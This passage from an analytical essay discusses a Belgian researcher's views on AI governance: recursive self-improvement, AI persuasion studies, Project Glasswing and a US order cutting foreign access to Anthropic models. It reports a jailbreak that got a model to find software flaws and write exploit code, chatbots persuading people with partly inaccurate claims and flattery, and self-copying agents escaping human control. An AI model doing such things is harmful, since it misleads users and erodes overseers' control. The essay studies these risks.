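So rivals can cooperate, but their rivalry seems to limit what they will agree to. Trump said at the September meeting that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, the motive Ginis had described. Even the incident channel was vague. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A warning system is also far easier to agree on than how to stop people from building certain AI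 systems at all, which is the question Ginis raised in his column.

### AI that builds its own successors

That question became more pressing in June 2026, when Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own more capable successors. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that improve their own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence.

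Ginis discussed the warning on *VRT NWS Laat*, a late-evening news programme of the Flemish public broadcaster. According to VUB's two-sentence summary of the interview, he said that self-improving AI would mark a new threshold in AI safety and that governments and researchers need to think carefully about how to govern frontier models. This does not establish that he shares Anthropic's view of the timing or supports its proposals.

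Marina Favaro and Jack Clark gave the warning in Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*. They wrote that recursive self-improvement had not happened and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. A month earlier, Clark had estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

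Much of their evidence came from inside the company. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a standard test of speeding up the training code for a small AI model, Claude achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

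The evidence that Claude can decide what to work on is weaker. Favaro and Clark took 129 moments at which an Anthropic researcher had gone off course and asked various models for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. But according to a footnote, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well. These results suggest that Claude could already catch some human mistakes but could not yet replace good human judgement.

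This matters because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Favaro and Clark apply to organisations. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. For example, if AI does 90% of AI research fifty times faster, the whole goes about 8.5 times faster. However fast the AI gets, the whole can never go more than ten times faster, because people still do the remaining tenth at human speed. If AI takes over that tenth as well, the limit disappears, and progress depends mainly on computing power and how efficiently the AI uses it. People would also no longer have to understand each model in order to build the next one. Favaro and Clark fear that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could then grow from one generation to the next, while people understand it less and less. That is a good reason to speak of a threshold, though it may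 not be the reason Ginis gave.

Critics attacked Anthropic's evidence and its motive. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that more AI-written code shows the technology is helpful, not that it has made "a great leap". The trade site Techzine argued that people had invented the important recent improvements, including methods that let models reason at length and use outside tools. Both publications noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that alarming claims about its products might help the sale.

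The commercial motive is a reason to want outside evidence, but it does not show that the claims are false. Researchers with no shares to sell have related worries. In a press release, the Flemish academy of sciences (KVAB, 2026) called for strict human control over AI agents that copy themselves. It used examples from biology to argue that AI need not be as intelligent as people to do great damage. Bacteria, for instance, become resistant to antibiotics without any intelligence. Copying differs from self-improvement, but people could lose control of either. The point about human inventions is a better objection to Anthropic's timing, and the agents whose research the original authors rejected are also evidence against that timing. But the first objection would be weak if AI learned to make such inventions too. By November, Anthropic was predicting that Claude would find ways to get more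 out of the same computing power "entirely by itself", in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about the industry.

Favaro and Clark wrote that the world should have the *option* to slow down or pause AI development, and that Anthropic expected to do so if the other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. This is more modest than the industry-wide pause that Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic was urging. Giansiracusa put the chance of a slowdown at zero. Favaro and Clark explain that it would be hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and whoever secretly carried on could take the lead. If the gain from taking the lead were ten times the loss from getting caught, cheating would be worthwhile unless the chance of getting caught were above 10/11, or about 91%. Preventing it would require very good inspectors or much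 higher penalties. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of each other's missiles during the Cold War, so distrust alone doesn't make such an agreement impossible, but that took decades, and Favaro and Clark doubt that there is so much time.

### Between AI safety and AI ethics

Ginis has not said in his columns whether he belongs to the AI safety camp or the AI ethics camp. The most plausible interpretation is that he has moved towards safety without giving up the concerns of ethics. His list of dangers in the Paris column includes unemployment and disinformation as well as loss of control. The last item on the list is his fear of decisions that people can no longer understand or control, which combines the old complaint about black boxes in hiring with the newer fear of runaway AI. Like many people in AI safety, he thinks sceptics underestimate the models. Some people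 in that camp give a probability of catastrophe, but he does not do so in his columns or in the VUB interview. He is also unenthusiastic about some of the industry's promises. When VUB asked him whether AGI would solve climate change, he answered that people already know how to solve it and mainly lack the will.

Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of algorithmic systems at Delft University of Technology, would probably object to the people Ginis sides with. In June 2023 he told Computable, a Dutch trade magazine, that AI developers and the companies that profit from them had hijacked the debate. By calling their technology superintelligent, he said, they persuade politicians that its adoption is unavoidable and that they know best how to regulate it. Meanwhile, he said, people ignore the damage AI already does: its energy use, its poor treatment of minority languages, its influence on elections,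 and the psychological harm to the underpaid workers who label its data. Dobbe thinks safety depends less on how clever a system is than on how an organisation builds it into its work, supervises it and maintains it. He cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm.

The first part of this criticism could apply to Ginis, who opened the Paris column with forecasts from Altman and Amodei. But he objects to governments treating their companies as national assets and making private deals with them, a position the companies would hardly welcome. Like Dobbe, he wants politicians to take the lead.

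In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether talk of future dangers distracts people from present ones, in online experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Politicians may react differently, because they have limited time and have to choose what to put on an agenda. The Paris summit is a small test of that. It gave much more room to energy, work and languages, as Dobbe would have wanted, and much less to superintelligence, but its participants still made few firm commitments on present harms. Something other than talk of superintelligence was holding them back, and the competition that Ginis describes is a plausible cause.

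His VUB colleague Tim Brys, who also does research on AI, recommends going slowly. In an interview with VUB about *En toen was er AI* ("And then there was AI"), a book he wrote with the philosopher François Levrau, Brys uses the sociologist William Ogburn's idea of *cultural lag*, in which technology changes quickly and habits, values and laws catch up only after the damage is done. He also worries that AI companies have so much money and power that they could threaten democracy. Ginis would probably agree with most of this, but his advice is different. Brys wants students to do the boring work themselves, because they need it to learn to think, and he would happily bring back paper exams. Ginis tells people to assume that AI will soon be able to do whatever they set their students, and urges Belgians to give AI harder work.

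Ginis calls the acceleration dangerous and also wants Belgians to use AI more. These positions are consistent, since the danger comes mainly from building ever stronger models, not from using the existing ones well. But the money that heavier users pay helps finance the next model.

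## His proposals for Europe: protection against manipulation and secure access to American AI

In his column on the Paris summit, Ginis proposed only saying openly that the priorities were wrong. He went further in two articles he co-wrote for *De Standaard* in 2026. In late May, he and Sam Klein called for an organised defence against AI that manipulates people. In mid-June, he, Andres Algaba and Brecht Verbeken argued that Europe should bargain for secure access to the best American models instead of trying to build its own rival to them.

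Both articles respond to Claude Mythos, a family of models from Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that the first of them, Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking to release. It gave the model to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair flaws before attackers with similar models found them. Under this programme, called Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

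### A Glasswing for the mind

Ginis and Klein want something similar for *cognitive security*, the protection of people's beliefs and judgement against manipulation. Klein helped to found Public AI and the Knowledge Futures Group, and has a role in governing Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. He and Ginis note that Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview to hack. The ability emerged as the model got better at coding, reasoning and working on its own. They expect the same of persuasion, since a model better at language and reasoning should also be better at understanding and influencing people.

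The leap in hacking was at least partly real. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. The tests mostly measure whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws, because Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The 10,000 flaws that open Ginis and Klein's article are therefore weaker evidence of a leap than the model's skill at exploiting known flaws.

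The inference from hacking to persuasion is weaker. Hacking is easy to practise because a model can test within seconds whether an attack on a program works. It takes longer to find out whether someone has changed their mind, and the person may not know.

Ginis and Klein expect manipulation to come from several sources. A chatbot optimised to be agreeable can mislead people by telling them what they want to hear, even if nobody intends it to. Recommendation and advertising systems learn over billions of interactions what holds attention, and fear, anger and gambling hold it well. Ginis has studied this kind of feedback loop for years, and he and Klein think it may be the most important source. Some people also use AI to manipulate others on purpose. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video meeting in which all the other participants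 were AI-generated fakes. Ginis and Klein fear subtler versions, in which AI agents study a person's social media and choose the tone and moment most likely to change whom that person trusts or votes for. All of these can work by overload, because people who are outraged about one topic have less attention for others.

They suggest that a Glasswing for cognition could start with a shared registry of known manipulation techniques, like security researchers' databases of software flaws. It could also test models for flattery and persuasive power before wide release, and require openness about systems that produce text for large audiences, especially personalised text. They do not say who should join or fund it, or whether it should have the power to enforce its findings.

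### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The best evidence on the threat comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, which *Science* published in December 2025. In three experiments covering 707 political issues, 76,977 British adults twice rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale. Between the two ratings, most of them discussed the statement, for nine minutes on average, with one of 19 language models that the researchers had told to argue for a particular side. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

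The models moved people by 9.4 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. However, the British participants were paid volunteers, and the researchers doubt that many people would sit through a long, fact-heavy political discussion in their free time. Opinions about candidates may also be harder to shift. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

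General capability mattered less for persuasiveness than Ginis and Klein assume. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the last stage of training. OpenAI was probably not aiming for persuasiveness, which would support Ginis and Klein's view that it can arise as a by-product. The difference between the versions also means that a safety body would have to test updates as well as new models.

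They also predict that AI will increasingly work out for whom, when and why a message is effective. In the British experiments, personal information added only 0.43 points. But the models received only the participants' initial opinions and reasons and, in some conditions, nine facts such as age and party. A chatbot that someone has confided in for months would have far more information. Ginis and Klein cite research in which GPT-4 out-argued human opponents, probably an experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues. In that experiment, GPT-4 had a clear advantage only when it received personal details about the other person, so how much such information helps is still an open question.

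In the British experiments, the models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with facts, or what looked like facts. In an average conversation they made 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. In the most persuasive conditions they made 22.1, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, so the number of inaccurate claims per conversation rose from roughly one to six or seven. Yet the inaccuracies do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more convincing. A model that used only accurate claims might therefore be nearly as persuasive, and fact-checkers could not protect people from it.

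### Deciding what counts as manipulation

This finding complicates a registry modelled on those for software flaws. A software flaw makes a program do something its makers did not intend. Other people can reproduce it, and a patch removes it. Ginis and Klein concede that the human mind has no intended function, so it is much less clear where persuasion ends and exploitation begins. They note that conversations with language models have led people away from conspiracy theories and can just as easily lead them towards such theories. If the registry judged a technique by the beliefs it produces, someone would have to decide which beliefs are correct, which is tolerable when the question is whether people landed on the moon but not when it is how high taxes should be.

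A registry of methods would be more workable. It could list impersonating a colleague, hiding that a speaker is a machine and inventing evidence, which people can condemn whatever their politics. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has similarly banned AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this is likely to cause significant harm. Such harm will often be hard to prove because people whose beliefs have shifted tend to construct a justification afterwards, as Ginis and Klein point out. A list of methods would also not cover a chatbot that argues one party's case to millions of voters around the clock with accurate facts, and people would disagree about whether that is manipulation or campaigning.

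Flaws are also hard to repair. Security researchers usually keep a new flaw secret for up to 90 days so that the software's makers can fix it first. Even so, volunteers and companies had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. People can't be patched like software, so both manipulators and their targets would learn from a registry. The repairs would have to be made in the AI systems, which makes testing before release the most promising part of the proposal. But such testing would miss gains in persuasiveness made after release. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model that anyone can download and had a second model pick the most persuasive of its possible replies. This raised its effect from about six points to nine, at least matching the older GPT-4o.

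Glasswing's partners own or maintain the software under threat, so they have a reason to pay for its defence. Ginis and Klein admit that human attention has no such owner. The companies that know most about influencing people are the platforms and AI developers, whose systems Ginis and Klein describe as part of the problem. A government could pay instead, but it would help decide what counts as manipulation, and governments also try to persuade voters.

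### The American order of 12 June

Project Glasswing also depended on one American company, and therefore on the American government. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners. Three days later the US Department of Commerce restricted foreign access to both. Ginis, Algaba and Verbeken wrote that Anthropic had taken Fable 5 offline for everyone after the government decided to make it available "to American citizens only". They concluded that a single order from Washington could cut Europe off from the most advanced AI.

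They were right about that, but the order was somewhat different. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving foreign nationals access to either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, but the legal definition leaves out lawful residents, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for all users, including Americans. Its other models were unaffected, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Europeans therefore lost the best models for a while but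 kept the ones they had been using a week earlier.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic linked the order to a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same.

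The government let a set of American organisations regain access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still working with the government to extend access to Glasswing's international partners. Some of these had only just joined, as Anthropic had announced about 150 new partners based in more than 15 countries ten days before the order.

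### Access instead of a European model

Ginis and colleagues wrote their article while the models were offline and many people were calling for a European one. They say that building a model that can compete at the top is "simply impossible". The best models help to build their successors, a milder form of the self-improvement that Anthropic had warned about, so whoever leads also improves fastest. The leaders also attract the most talented researchers. Ginis and colleagues think this explains why Meta, Microsoft and xAI struggle to keep up with Anthropic and OpenAI despite having plenty of money. Training also requires scarce chips, and they consider this the main reason China has not caught up. They argue that a government that reserves its best AI for Americans is unlikely to let others buy the chips to build a rival.

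This is a good argument against trying to overtake Anthropic, but a weaker one against building a model that is a year behind. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months. If so, the leaders' advantage lasts months, though they will have better models by then. China's position can also support the case for building a model. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, was among those that reproduced the Amazon findings in Anthropic's tests. It is an *open-weight* model, which means that anyone can download the numbers that make it up and run it on their own computers. The Trump administration scrapped a rule in 2025 that would have capped chip sales to many countries, so its policy is less predictable than the article suggests.

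Ginis and colleagues want Europe to trade "full sovereignty for mutual dependence". AI sovereignty is the ability of a state or region to use advanced AI without depending on a foreign government or company. They would settle for guaranteed access to American models, computers in Europe to run them on, joint safety testing, and emergency protocols that do not suddenly exclude allies. To get these, they say Europe should be present where Americans make decisions, negotiate with one voice and win over the AI companies, which do not want to lose one of their largest export markets. It should also make itself harder to do without. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Imec, a research centre in Leuven, has rare expertise and equipment. The three consider this leverage far from enough and want Europe to acquire more, for example in energy and computing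 power.

In *The grand delusion*, a paper for the think tank MCC Brussels, Lewis (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, though he is more hostile to the EU. He calls digital sovereignty a myth and recommends building more companies like ASML, on which the rest of the world depends.

### The case for building anyway

Mark Coeckelbergh, a Belgian philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, disagrees. In *Europa moet niet proberen om Silicon Valley te kopiëren* ("Europe should not try to copy Silicon Valley"), an interview with Hulstaert in the magazine *Knack* two months before the order, he said that Europe should develop its own technology from its own political and cultural tradition. He said Europeans trust the state more than Americans do, which leaves more room to direct technology towards the public interest. In his view, a European model has to be good enough to be a credible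 alternative, but it does not have to be the best in the world.

His main objection is that a few billionaires largely determine the future without democratic control. Guaranteed access would give Europeans a more reliable supply of AI but would not change that, because Anthropic and OpenAI would still decide how their products behave. On this point the two *De Standaard* articles are in tension. If a change in training can make a chatbot noticeably more persuasive and less accurate, as happened with GPT-4o, then Europeans who get advice from American chatbots depend on American companies for part of their cognitive security. Coeckelbergh also worries about manipulation, and describes a kind of influence that feels like one's own choice.

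His proposal has a weakness that the Dutch research organisation TNO identified in *Is AI made in Europe automatically responsible AI?* (2026). People who want technology with European values are often vague about how to build those values in. A European company that sells advertising could train its chatbot to hold people's attention as ruthlessly as an American one. Public ownership or openness would be a more definite requirement than European origin. For example, Swiss universities released the language model Apertus in 2025, with documented training data and weights that anyone can download. It is well behind the most capable models, but outsiders can inspect it and no foreign government can switch it off.

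### Whether mutual dependence would protect Europe

Europeans had lost access to American technology for political reasons even before the order of 12 June. Sogeti's *Access Denied* (2026) opens with the American sanctions of February 2025 against the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The court's chief prosecutor reportedly lost his Microsoft email account, though Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. The American government made the decision in both cases, so a promise from an American company would not have been enough. Ginis and colleagues recognise this, since they want agreements with the government as well.

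Such an agreement would need a threat behind it, and withholding ASML's machines would be a clumsy one. Anthropic's models became unavailable within hours, whereas a halt in ASML's deliveries would affect chip factories over months or years, and the largest of these are in Taiwan and South Korea. Withholding maintenance would do harm sooner, but to the same factories. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, so Belgium or the European Commission could not make the threat alone. ASML also needs American parts, which the United States could withhold in return.

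Running American models on computers in Europe would help less than it seems to. The order depended on nationality as well as location, and an American company running its model in Antwerp would still have to obey. Sending the weights to Europe might give Washington a firmer legal basis for such an order. According to Harvard Law Review, it is doubtful that answering a foreigner's questions over the internet counts as an export, but giving someone the weights probably does. Computers in Europe would provide real protection only if a European operator had the right and the technical means to keep the model running against an American order. Anthropic has little reason to grant that for its most valuable property, and Washington has even less reason to allow it.

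In June, Europeans may have benefited from an unplanned mutual dependence. Because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, the order also hurt American customers, who had good reason to want it lifted. Once AI companies can check nationality, a similar order could exclude only foreigners, which would be politically much easier. The early return of Mythos 5 to selected American organisations was a step in that direction.

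Ginis and colleagues say that turning away from the Americans means choosing isolation. But Europe could bargain for the best American models and also maintain a weaker one of its own, or at least the computers and expertise to run open-weight models. In a dispute, a hospital or bank that could switch to this backup within a day would have a worse service but wouldn't lose it. The backup would also strengthen Europe's negotiating position, because Europe would be harder to threaten if it could manage without a deal. This would cost much less than a race to the frontier, and it is compatible with their argument.

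In 2025 Ginis complained that states treat AI as a strategic asset and make deals behind closed doors. The order fits that complaint. An American official said that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). His remedy, however, accepts the approach he criticised, since he wants Europe to collect strategic assets of its own and use them as leverage. That may be realistic, and joint safety testing would restore some of the cooperation he found lacking in Paris. But an agreement between European leaders, Washington and two or three companies could easily become another deal behind closed doors. The Americans might ask for weaker European AI rules in return, and the article sets no limit on what Europe should concede.
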